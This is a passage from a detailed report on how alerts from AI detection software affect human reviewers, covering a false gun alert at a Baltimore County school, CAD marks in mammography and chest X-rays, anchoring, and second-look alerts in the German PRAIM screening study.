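This is encouraging for alerts that ask people to check something, but the AI in that experiment was always correct. The result therefore shows that a question can help people reach a right answer the software already has, but not that it helps them notice when the software is wrong. "Were these lines there in 2024?" still strongly hints that the lines matter, and a reader could follow a misleading question just as she might follow a misleading verdict.

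Evaluating an argument also differs from searching an image, because all the words are in front of the reader. A question about a mammogram is useful only if the person reading it can find the feature in question and see it well enough to answer.

Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people received an AI recommendation with an explanation, either before or after making their own decision, or received only the explanation. All three versions improved their decisions, but people learned more only when they received the explanation without a recommendation. Leaving out the recommendation may encourage people to work through the information themselves.

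### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system flagged a student with a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a gun. Human reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came to the school.

The system, made by a company called Omnilert, searches images from school cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives this timeline:

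| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **7:04 pm** | Omnilert issued the alert for review |
| **7:05–7:06 pm** | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department reviewed it and cancelled it |
| **7:17 pm** | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| **7:23 pm** | The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

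Omnilert's staff had already looked at the image and forwarded it, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Body-camera footage described in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* shows officers handcuffing and searching students, but they found no gun.

It is unclear what the system had detected. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that a company spokesperson attributed the detection to lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. An alert that named the suspicious feature might have helped reviewers explain why they rejected the alert.

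#### How the cancellation got lost

Five people from the school system and ten from the police received the alert. Only the safety staff were supposed to decide what to do. The school system said in its statement that other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text message while she still had the original alert open. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook that message, and the principal told investigators that she noticed it only after contacting the police.

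Four students filed a lawsuit in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the complaint, the principal took a screenshot of the student more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it. No court has ruled on these allegations. By the time the first patrol arrived, a detection that three people had rejected had become a report of a person with a weapon.

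The complaint also alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. Yet the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. Alerts with a high rating may have been right more often than the rest, but "90%" could lead a principal to believe that nine in ten such alerts show a real gun. Unless the company can show that its ratings match actual results, a message should use the record of past alerts, for example "Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts has needed police". Even that figure would not justify skipping the review, since people could die if a real gun is missed.

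#### What the messages needed to include

An alert sent for awareness should make the recipient's role clear. An invented example might read: "Possible gun, not confirmed. The safety office is reviewing this image. Do not report this alert to police yourself. If you see a weapon, call 911." The last sentence matters because a principal at the scene may know something the reviewers don't.

The cancellation needed to replace the alert wherever someone might open it. It could have read, for example, "CANCELLED 7:06 pm. No gun: student holding a bag of crisps. Do not send police." This text should appear across the image and stay visible when someone zooms in. If the complaint is right about the timing of the screenshot, the copy that reached the police would have shown the cancellation. A copy made before 7:06 would not show it, so every image also needs a time and a reference number that the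 police can use to look up its current status.

The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format. The inspector general also recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts. Both changes should help. If fewer people received alerts, fewer could restart a response by accident, but the remaining recipients would still need to see the cancellation.

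Reviewers can also be wrong, so a principal who sees a real gun in a cancelled image should be able to object. Omnilert's response to the lawsuit, that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", therefore goes too far. The school system has since told administrators to contact its safety or school directors if they have concerns. A "Disagree: call reviewer now" button on the cancellation would make this easy to remember. At Kenwood, it could have put the principal in touch with someone who had already recognised the bag of crisps, before she called the police.

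## Pointing to the place that needs checking

If an alert names only "the upper outer part of the left breast", the radiologist still has to find the converging lines herself, whereas a box drawn around them shows her where they are.

People see fine detail only in the central one or two degrees of their vision, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so they search an image by moving their eyes over it piece by piece. A correct mark removes most of this searching. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), each box covered about 0.6% of the mammogram.

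In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists who read 180 chest X-rays, once with CAD boxes and once without. On the 96 X-rays where a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, the radiologists first looked at the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner with the box and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. All three identified more of these abnormalities with the boxes (83% to 99%, against 64% to 82% without).

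The radiologists also took 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray with the boxes, and their eyes covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. This suggests that a mark need not make people neglect the rest of an image. However, the session with boxes always came first, so some of the extra looking may reflect an unfamiliar task. Matsumoto and colleagues also cite a larger mammography study by Gommers and others, in which readers with AI support looked longer at the abnormalities but less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved.

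A location also makes the monitor's claim easier to check, provided that the person knows what she is looking at. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the false marks were on harmless loops, branches and widenings of arteries that can resemble an aneurysm. The marks mainly swayed the inexperienced readers, who were less able to recognise a harmless loop. These readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 readings with the marks, compared with 9 of 30 without.

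### Targets outside the mark

Kunar and Watson describe two ways a misplaced mark can cause a miss. It may draw the person to one area so that she searches less of the rest, or it may change her judgement of something she has already found elsewhere.

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence for both. In each of its five experiments, 24 people without medical expertise searched for pictures of real masses that the researchers had pasted onto mammograms. Three of the experiments used red boxes. On images with a mass, the box was correctly placed 60% of the time, misplaced 20% of the time and missing 20% of the time, the same split as in the later experiments on warnings.

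| Share of cancers missed | Images with a mass | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 2, one particular cancer** | 50% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| **Experiment 2, one particular cancer** | 2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| **Experiment 4, several kinds of mass** | 50% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |
| **Experiment 4, several kinds of mass** | 4% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
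| **Experiment 5, several kinds of mass** | 50% | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% |

People missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place. As in Patterson and Kunar's experiments, that difference alone can't show how much correct cues helped and how much incorrect ones hurt. This study, however, has a baseline from Experiment 3, whose participants searched for the same kinds of mass without boxes. At 50% prevalence, they missed 8.5% of the cancers.

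Participants in Experiment 5 did better than this on cancers inside a box and worse on the others. Their overall miss rate, weighted by how often each situation occurred, was 8.0%, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. They raised false alarms no more often than participants in Experiment 3. This result, with software that boxed only 60% of the cancers correctly, is close to the break-even point described earlier.

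The boxes seemed more useful when masses were rare. Participants missed 20.0% of the cancers in Experiment 3 and 9.9% in Experiment 4. But those in Experiment 4 also reported a mass on about 36% of the mass-free images, compared with 13% in Experiment 3, so they may have found more cancers partly because they were more willing to report a mass. The two experiments also had different participants, and false-alarm rates varied a lot between individuals.

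The miss rate outside the box is probably understated, too. Participants pressed a key to say whether a mass was present, without pointing to it, so someone who mistook the boxed tissue for a mass got credit for finding a cancer elsewhere on the image. In the low-prevalence part of Experiment 4, participants reported a mass on 47% of the mass-free images that had a box. If they made this mistake as often after overlooking a cancer outside the box, they overlooked about 46% of those cancers, rather than the recorded 24%.

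In Experiment 2, when the cancer was rare, participants missed it more often on images with no box (25.8%) than on images with a box in the wrong place (14.8%). They also took slightly longer over normal images with a box than over those without one. These results do not fit the idea that a box simply distracts people. A misplaced box may have prompted participants to look more closely at the whole image, which would help most when the target is easy to recognise, as this one was. The miss rate on images with no box was also significantly higher than the miss rate in Experiment 1, which had no boxes. Marking some images can therefore make people less thorough with the others.

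Participants in Experiments 4 and 5 also had to judge whether each mass they reported was cancerous or benign. In Experiment 4, they classified 60% of the cancers correctly when the box was elsewhere, against 74% when there was no box. The cancers were unmarked in both cases, so the lack of a mark can't explain the gap. Kunar and Watson have found similar effects in some of their experiments but not all.

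In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had already found that people searching for a letter T among Ls missed more of the unmarked targets, as Kunar and colleagues note. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, then tracked eye movements during an artificial task modelled on mammography. They found that simple marks increased these misses more when targets were rare, as they are in most uses of monitors. None of these experiments involved luggage or professional screeners, so the size of the effect at an airport is uncertain.

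### How radiologists differ

The eye-tracking averages conceal a big difference among the three radiologists in the chest X-ray study. The software was a simulation, and the researchers deliberately left 24 of the 120 abnormalities without a box. The numbers each radiologist found follow from the published percentages:

| Unmarked abnormalities found, out of 24 | With boxes on other findings | No boxes at all |
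|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist 1** | 17 | 14 |
| **Radiologist 2** | 2 | 16 |
| **Radiologist 3** | 13 | 11 |

On 12 of these X-rays, a box marked something harmless instead. Radiologist 2 found none of those 12 abnormalities in the session with boxes, but found eight of them in the session without boxes. This radiologist's answers matched the boxes, or their absence, on 95% of all the X-rays.

It is unclear whether Radiologist 2 searched less or saw the abnormalities and dismissed them, because Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only on correctly marked X-rays. On those, Radiologist 2 covered slightly more of the lungs with the boxes than without. Three readers are too few to establish how common this pattern is, but the results show that a department could introduce marks, see average coverage rise and still have one radiologist who misses almost everything the software misses.

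*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a real commercial AI product. Three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without the software and at least six weeks later with it. The software coloured suspicious areas and gave each a score. With the software, the radiologists recalled 16 cancers they had missed before, but failed to recall 39 they had caught without it. The number of healthy women they recalled fell from 124 to 53.

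Much of this was the radiologists becoming more reluctant to recall anyone. The software's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and was too strict for a list in which half the women had it. The marks and scores appeared together, so the study can't separate the effect of showing a location from the effect of the score. Still, the radiologists often gave up their own suspicions. Those in the two reading positions did so for 29% and 17% of the suspicious examinations that showed distorted tissue, but for only 8% of those with calcifications, which are easier to see. Most of the distortions they dropped were in healthy women, so dropping them was usually right.

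### Boxes, outlines, heat maps and descriptions

Designers can show a location in several ways. A *heat map* colours the image according to how suspicious the software finds each part.

| Form | Precision | What it covers | If the reader hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box** | Approximate, with some normal tissue inside | Only what lies under its lines | The full image returns |
| **Outline** | High, if the software can find the edge | The edge of the finding | The edge becomes visible again |
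| **Heat map** | Graded, with vague borders | The tissue itself, unless the colour is faint | The tissue becomes visible again |
| **Text beside the image** | Low, because it names only a region | Nothing | Little changes |

A thick outline may hide the edge of a mass, which radiologists rely on partly to judge whether the mass is cancer. The edge tends to be spiky in a cancer and smooth in a benign mass. An outline also implies that the software has found exactly where the abnormality ends. If it has found only a rough location, a box is less misleading.

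A heat map can show that one area is more suspicious than another, but it needs a key to explain the colours. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' software coloured any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, but classed an examination as positive only if it scored at least 40. A radiologist could therefore see a coloured spot on a mammogram that the software had classed as negative. Some heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the score, and those parts may not contain the abnormality.

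One solution to the problem of covered tissue is a transparency control. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Moturu, Komolafe and colleagues (2026) built a red overlay for scans of children with an inherited high risk of cancer, with a slider that let radiologists set the colour anywhere from invisible to solid. Two radiologists read 25 scans with the overlay and then 25 different scans without it. Both took longer on average with the overlay. One marked more suspicious places with it and the other marked fewer. The study didn't test the slider separately, and with two readers and no random assignment, it can't show whether the overlay caused these differences.

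The comparison in the table is based mostly on design reasoning. Kunar and colleagues and Matsumoto and colleagues tested boxes, while Patterson and Kunar tested messages without a location, and each study used different images and participants. A thin box that the reader can hide with one key, with a short description beside it, seems a sensible default. Hiding the box uncovers the tissue but doesn't make the reader forget where the box was, so it can't restore an independent first look.

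### Video, patient traces and logs

A monitor can also point to a moment in a video. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* describes an eye-tracking study that used videos made from CT scans to simulate a journey through the colon. Forty-two readers watched videos of 15 cases, which the researchers had prepared with and without marks. The marks drew the readers' attention to the polyps. Each case had only one polyp, so the study couldn't show whether a mark on one polyp leads people to miss a second.

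For most other data, the case for giving an exact location is design reasoning by analogy with images. These examples are invented:

| Data | What the alert points to | What to show beside it | What the person might overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security video** | Camera 12, 14:03:20 to 14:03:35, by the loading door | The minute before, and the neighbouring camera | A second person elsewhere in the picture |
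| **Heart trace** | 02:14:10 to 02:14:22, no heartbeat detected | The finger pulse over the same seconds | A slow decline during the previous hours |
| **Server log** | Line 48,213, new administrator account | Other actions by the same user | An earlier login with a stolen password |

In each case, the alert should point people to evidence that could prove the monitor wrong. If the finger pulse continues while the heart trace is flat, a loose electrode is more likely than a stopped heart. A nurse who sees only the flat section can't tell which it is. If there is any doubt, she should go to the patient first.

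Unlike a mammogram, a log is too long for anyone to look over in full. An engineer alerted to line 48,213 won't read the other lines to see what the monitor missed, so the designer has to choose which ones to show. Lines from the same user or machine are often more useful than the 20 lines before and after, which may come from unrelated programs. The alert should open the original log at the flagged line rather than send a copied excerpt, so that the engineer can widen the search.

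The location given in an alert should also be no more precise than the monitor. Some monitors score a patient's data in five-minute blocks, and their alerts should give the whole block. A nurse who is given an exact second may check only that moment, find nothing and dismiss the alert, even though there is a real problem four minutes later in the data.

### Keeping the rest of the case in view

The most direct safeguard is to have people search the whole image before any marks appear. Kunar found that this led to fewer misses overall than showing the marks from the start, without increasing false alarms. But she also cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and others in which people covered less of the image in this first search than when no marks were coming.

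Marks can instead appear only on request. In one of Drew and colleagues' experiments, people clicked on a part of the image to see the software's result for it. This version did not make people miss more unmarked targets, perhaps because they had to choose where to look before the software could influence them. But people may not ask for the marks. When Kunar let 20 participants decide whether to see them, they chose to on only 34% of images. A radiologist who never clicks on a cancer she has overlooked gets no help with it, so this design loses some of the benefit of an alert.

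*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports no benefit from showing people which areas they have already searched, even though they remember this poorly. Such feedback could also falsely reassure a radiologist, who may look straight at a cancer without noticing it, as some students did with the spacecraft readings.

Designers could also ask readers to judge every region, including those without a mark. Readers in the aneurysm study used a form to rate every segment of the arteries at the front of the brain for the presence of an aneurysm. Several of them said that having AI results encourages complacency and that radiologists should deliberately review every segment anyway. The study had no group without the form, so the form's effect is unknown. Filling it in for every scan would take time, but a shorter form could cover only the regions where the hospital's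 own records show that the software misses most.

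## Alerts before, during or after the person's own judgement

A hospital that wants a radiologist's independent opinion has to get it before she sees the software's marks, because hiding them afterwards can't undo their influence. When cases come one at a time, as in reading scans or checking passports, designers can choose from four main sequences of alert and judgement.

| Sequence | What she sees before judging | Extra time | How a problem can still get through |
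|---|---|---|---|
| **Output first** | A label or score, before she opens the case | None, and she may read "normal" cases faster | She searches less because of the label |
| **Output alongside** | The case and the output together | Time spent looking at the marks | The output sways her or draws her away from the rest of the case |
| **Output on request** | The case alone, unless she asks | A second look whenever she asks | She doesn't ask about a problem she has overlooked |
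| **Output on contradiction** | The case alone | Recording a judgement every time, plus a second look when the software disagrees | She and the software make the same mistake, so no alert appears |

A second-look alert shows the software's output only when it contradicts a judgement the person has already made. A variant shows the output after every judgement, even when the software agrees. According to Kunar, American rules for CAD similarly require radiologists to read the mammogram without the software's marks before they view it with them.

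The main argument for waiting until the person has made a judgement is *anchoring*, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Suppose a radiologist working alone would put the chance of cancer at 30%. If she sees the system's figure of 5% first, she may start from that, find reasons to raise it, and stop at 15%. If she writes down 30% before the 5% appears, she starts from her own figure and may come down only to 25%.

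Judging first therefore protects her when the software is wrong, but makes her slower to accept a correction when the software is right. In the break-even condition, this should reduce the loss *l* on problems the software misses, and may reduce the gain *g* on problems it flags. Some of the loss may remain if people search less thoroughly at first, as in Du-Crow and others' eye-tracking study.

### Marks that appear after a first answer

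Kunar compared these sequences in two experiments, each with 20 people who had no training in reading mammograms. Each person judged 1,000 images with the boxes shown with the image and 1,000 with the boxes shown only after they had given a first answer. One image in ten contained a cancer. The boxes were correct, misplaced or missing as often as in her other studies.

| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
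|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Alongside the image | 26% | 30% |
| **1** | On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| **2** | Alongside the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| **2** | After every first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, people asked for the boxes about as often on images without cancer as on images with it. They raised fewer false alarms than when the boxes appeared automatically, probably because they left the boxes hidden on about two-thirds of images and so never saw most of the false ones. When they did ask, a false box misled them more often than one that appeared automatically.

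Kunar recommends judging first as the default in clinics, but the second experiment supports that order less clearly than it appears to. When the box was on the cancer, people missed more cancers if it appeared after their first answer (11%) than if it was there from the start (6%). Kunar suggests that some people stuck to their first answer and dismissed a correct box. When there was no box, the order made no significant difference, so holding back the boxes did not measurably help with the cancers that the software had missed.

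The whole improvement therefore came from images with the box in the wrong place, even though a misplaced box doesn't show where the cancer is. People's second answers took about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they did not search again thoroughly. Kunar's explanation is that they trusted the software to have spotted something they had missed. Some of the corrections may also have been luck, because participants again did not have to point to the cancer.

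The overall figures may also exaggerate the benefit. Kunar's statistical test gave the three box positions equal weight, although correct boxes were three times as common as either of the others. If the totals of 21% and 29% are also equal-weight averages, weighting them by how often each position occurred would reduce the advantage from 8 percentage points to about 3.

The second answer added about 40% to the time per image. Radiologists take much longer over their first reading, so the percentage could be very different in a clinic.

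### Advice on request

A more recent study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), used a real AI system and a task in which people are often wrong. Members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI, an openly available face-recognition model, was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

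In the first of three experiments, 80 people judged half of the pairs with the software's answer shown alongside, and could press a key to see it for the other half. They did so on 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same for both halves.

People agreed with the software more often when they had requested its answer than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. They were most accurate on pairs the software got wrong when they had not asked for its answer, but they also made more errors on pairs where they had not looked at the software's correct answer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

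In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the software's answer and could request a score showing how similar it rated the two faces. They requested it on 12.6% of pairs, and more often when the answer was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). However, after requesting the score they also rejected more correct answers, and the option did not improve their accuracy. The score was a single percentage and did not point to anything in the faces that they could check.

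These results make it doubtful that an "Ask the AI" button can serve as a safety check, although it may help a radiologist who has found something and wants another opinion on it.

Other research supports making people think before they accept advice, though not this particular method. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are interface steps designed to prompt analytical thinking. These reduced over-reliance on the AI more than showing people an explanation did. According to Kokje and colleagues, the task involved choices about nutrition, and the published results pool advice on request with other designs, so the effect of advice on request alone is unknown.

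Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A hospital that chose its software by staff preference might therefore reject the version that helped staff most. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, benefited more than others, and a department can't assume that all its staff are like this at the end of a shift.

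Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied the question of order with veterinary radiologists. Kokje and colleagues cite both studies for the idea that the weight people give advice depends on when they receive it.

### Advice only when the software disagrees

In their third experiment, Kokje and colleagues tested a second-look alert. Eighty-six people each judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the software's answer alongside, and 40 where the software's answer appeared only if it contradicted the answer they had just given. After a contradiction, they could keep or change their answer.

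The published percentages make it possible to follow 1,000 pairs through the second-look design:

| First answers | Pairs | What happened next | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software right, person right** | 827 | No alert | 0 |
| **Software right, person wrong** | 98 | Alert; the person corrected 58 | 40 |
| **Software wrong, person right** | 56 | Alert; the person kept 47 correct answers | 9 |
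| **Software wrong, person wrong** | 19 | No alert | 19 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 154 alerts | 68 |

People kept 84% of their correct answers after a false alert, but they also kept 41% of their wrong answers after a correct one. Final accuracy was 93.2% with alerts and 92.3% with the software's answer shown alongside, but the difference was not statistically significant. People did better with either design than with no AI.

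Participants were also more confident after rejecting wrong advice than after accepting correct advice. This fits the idea that people anchor on their own first answer, and it suggests that a second-look alert has to give them a good reason to change their minds.

The software's mistakes are a more serious weakness. It was wrong about 75 of 1,000 pairs. People got 21 of these wrong when they saw its answer alongside the pair, and 28 wrong when they had second-look alerts. This difference was significant, and Kokje and colleagues attribute it to the 19 pairs on which the person and the software made the same mistake, so no alert appeared.

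That is only part of the explanation. People got those 19 pairs wrong on their own, and false alerts then led them to abandon nine correct answers. Showing the software's answer alongside the pair seems to have done little harm, since people made 21 errors that way, close to the 19 they made alone. These figures are rough because each person saw only three of the software's mistakes per condition, but they give reason to doubt that recording a first judgement protects it from a bad alert.

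Kokje and colleagues' software could challenge either answer, whereas second-look alerts in cancer screening usually challenge only a judgement of "normal". They can help a radiologist find a cancer she missed, but they can't warn her that she is about to recall a healthy woman.

### Two sequences in German breast screening

PRAIM, the large German study, used software that showed a label before the reading and a second-look alert after it. Both fitted into the programme's usual routine, in which, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall her.

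The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the list of cases, so radiologists saw the tag before they opened the images. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed nothing until the radiologist had given her opinion. If she judged the examination unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

Radiologists could choose the AI viewer or their ordinary software for each examination. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the AI viewer, and the control group was the other 201,079. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group.

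#### The safety net

The software scored 3,959 examinations in the AI group as suspicious enough for an alert. The alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, which happened in 2,233 of them, or 0.9% of all examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases. The consensus conference recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer.

About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, a high rate for a condition found in about six women per 1,000. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

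PRAIM states that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is too strong, because a second radiologist also read every examination and might have caught some of them. Even so, the 204 cancers found through the safety net could plausibly account for much of the improvement, since the adjusted difference between the groups amounts to about 260 extra cancers detected in the AI group.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the number of diagnoses. Sixty-one of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and some cancers of this kind would never have caused harm. It is also unknown how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologist rejected had cancer. The researchers planned two to three years of follow-up to find out.

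The alert added little reading time overall. Median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those where the software made no prediction. If the alert caused the entire difference, it added about 43 hours of reading across the AI group, or 13 minutes per cancer. The actual increase was probably smaller, because suspicious images take longer to read even without an alert.

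Radiologists in PRAIM responded to alerts quite differently from those in the simulation behind the design. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used past mammograms and assumed that radiologists would accept every confident prediction. On that assumption, the combination raised a single radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. The PRAIM radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts. Some of these rejections were surely correct, but the simulation could not predict them because it did not model how radiologists would respond.

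#### The "normal" tag

The median reading time for examinations tagged "normal" was 16 seconds, about half the time for those without a prediction. This does not show that the tag made radiologists hurry, because examinations the software tags as normal are usually easier for people too, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

The software also calculated predictions for the control group, so we can compare what happened in each group to the examinations it classed as normal.

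| Examinations the software classed as normal | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sent to a consensus conference** | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| **Recalled** | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| **Biopsied before surgery, per 10,000** | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| **Cancers found** | 20 | 25 |
| **Cancers found, per 10,000** | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The AI group found 20 cancers among these examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. We would expect this shortfall if the tag made radiologists less careful, which would also fit the laboratory finding that people miss more cancers after an explicit all-clear than after silence.

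But the comparison can't prove complacency. There were so few cancers that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the underlying rates were equal. And if radiologists had been passing these examinations without checking them carefully, they should have recalled fewer women, but the AI group recalled slightly more.

The raw counts also do not correct for differences between the groups. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious findings. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged examination might have switched for the same reason. Any cancer she found would then count towards the control group if the other reader was not using the AI viewer either. Some radiologists in the control group had also seen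 the tag in the list before changing software, so it could still have influenced them.

Finally, in 59% of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other did not see the tag and could catch what a complacent colleague missed, which would hide some of the tag's effect. We also don't know how many cancers there were among the normal-tagged examinations. Finding fewer could mean that radiologists missed more or that there were fewer to find. To settle the question, researchers would need to show or hide the tag at random and then follow the women for several years.

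#### If nobody read the normal-tagged examinations

PRAIM also simulated a programme in which no radiologist looked at the images the software labelled "normal". Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations. Compared with the control group, the adjusted cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher (it was 17.6% higher in the actual study), and recalls would have been 15% lower.

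In the AI group, the programme recalled 1,905 women with normal-tagged examinations to find 20 cancers. That is 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven for the AI group as a whole. If two radiologists each spent 39 seconds on a normal-tagged examination, the average in the AI viewer, they would need about 168 hours of reading for each cancer found.

However, the simulation estimates the value of the human check from what radiologists found after many of them had seen the "normal" tag. If the tag made them less careful, a careful reading would find more cancers than the simulation suggests. At the control group's detection rate, the reading time per cancer found would fall to about 93 hours. That is still a lot, and a programme might reasonably use those hours elsewhere, but it should base the decision on how well radiologists read these images without seeing the tag.

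Vara, which makes the software, employs some of PRAIM's authors. It also paid for the earlier simulation study and employed several of its authors. PRAIM's researchers did disclose that they had to change their planned analysis because radiologists switched between viewers, and they published the anonymised data and the code, so others can check the results.

#### Other arrangements in screening

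PRAIM's report summarises three prospective studies from 2023 that gave the software other roles. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. Cancer detection was 20% higher than with standard double reading, though the lower end of the confidence interval was zero, and the recall rate was 2.2% instead of 2.0%. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software replaced one of the two radiologists, and 4% more cancers were detected with 4% fewer recalls. Ng and colleagues found additional cancers by using the software as an extra reader that could send cases for further discussion.

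Each of these studies compared one arrangement with standard reading. They also differed in software, thresholds and the number of people reading each image, so we can't tell from their results which order works best.

### Why second-look alerts are often false

A second-look alert can catch only problems that the person has just missed, so it has fewer real problems to find than an ordinary alert. In the earlier 10,000-case example, the monitor raises 1,042 alerts, 48 of them real. A person working alone would find 41 of those 48 problems, leaving seven for the second-look alert. If she also wrongly reports problems in 3% of the problem-free cases, about 964 false alerts remain.

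Only seven of the 971 second-look alerts are then real, or about 1 in 139, compared with 1 in 22 for the same monitor's ordinary alerts. The software works equally well in either order, but by then the person has already dealt with most of the real problems, while the false alerts remain.

A second-look alert therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a mark that appears from the start. PRAIM's software used one model for the "normal" tag, tuned to miss few cancers, and another for the safety net, tuned to raise few false alarms. The company set the safety-net threshold to select about 1.5% of examinations.

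### Chest X-rays and biopsies

With a looser threshold, the yield can be as low as in the example. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes applying commercial software to 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals after radiologists had signed their reports. One program examined the image and another extracted the findings from the written report. The system flagged any important finding detected in the image but not in the report.

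The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21%. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed them all and judged that 47 contained a missed finding that could affect the patient's treatment. The hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35, about 1 in 150 of the flagged X-rays. Twenty-five of these were lung nodules or masses, six were collapsed lungs and four were consolidations, areas where fluid or other material fills the lung.

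Some of the false alerts arose because the software could not match the image to the radiologist's wording. Reports often used phrases such as "known extensive disease" without listing each finding, so a radiologist who had seen everything could still appear to have missed something. Second-look alerts based on written reports depend on how well the software reads both the text and the image.

The outside radiologist needed less than five hours for the whole review, or about three seconds per X-ray and under nine minutes per confirmed finding. That is very efficient, but nobody checked the 5,242 X-rays that the radiologist dismissed. Like anyone searching for a rare target, a reviewer who expects more than 99% of alerts to be false may well miss some of the true ones.

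Pathologists have used second-look alerts in everyday work. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,954 breast biopsies at an Israeli laboratory between March 2020 and June 2021. The software examined the slides and raised an alert when it found signs of a more serious condition than the pathologist had diagnosed. It raised alerts for at most 590 cases, about 10% of the total.

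Three-quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis. The remaining quarter led pathologists to order extra tissue sections or stains, which measures extra work rather than confirmed errors. Sandbank and colleagues describe four corrected diagnoses in detail but do not give the total, so we can't tell what share of the alerts was right.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compared software with the completed reports on 848 stomach biopsies in the Welsh health service. The software found eight lesions that pathologists had missed. One was a cancer in a patient whose report described a benign ulcer. The other seven were patches of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. The software also raised false alerts in 39 cases, so roughly one in six of its challenges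 to the reports would have been correct.

| | Cases | Second-look alerts | Confirmed problems | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRAIM, mammograms** | 260,739 | 2,233 (0.9%) | 204 cancers (1 alert in 11) | Up to about 43 hours of reading |
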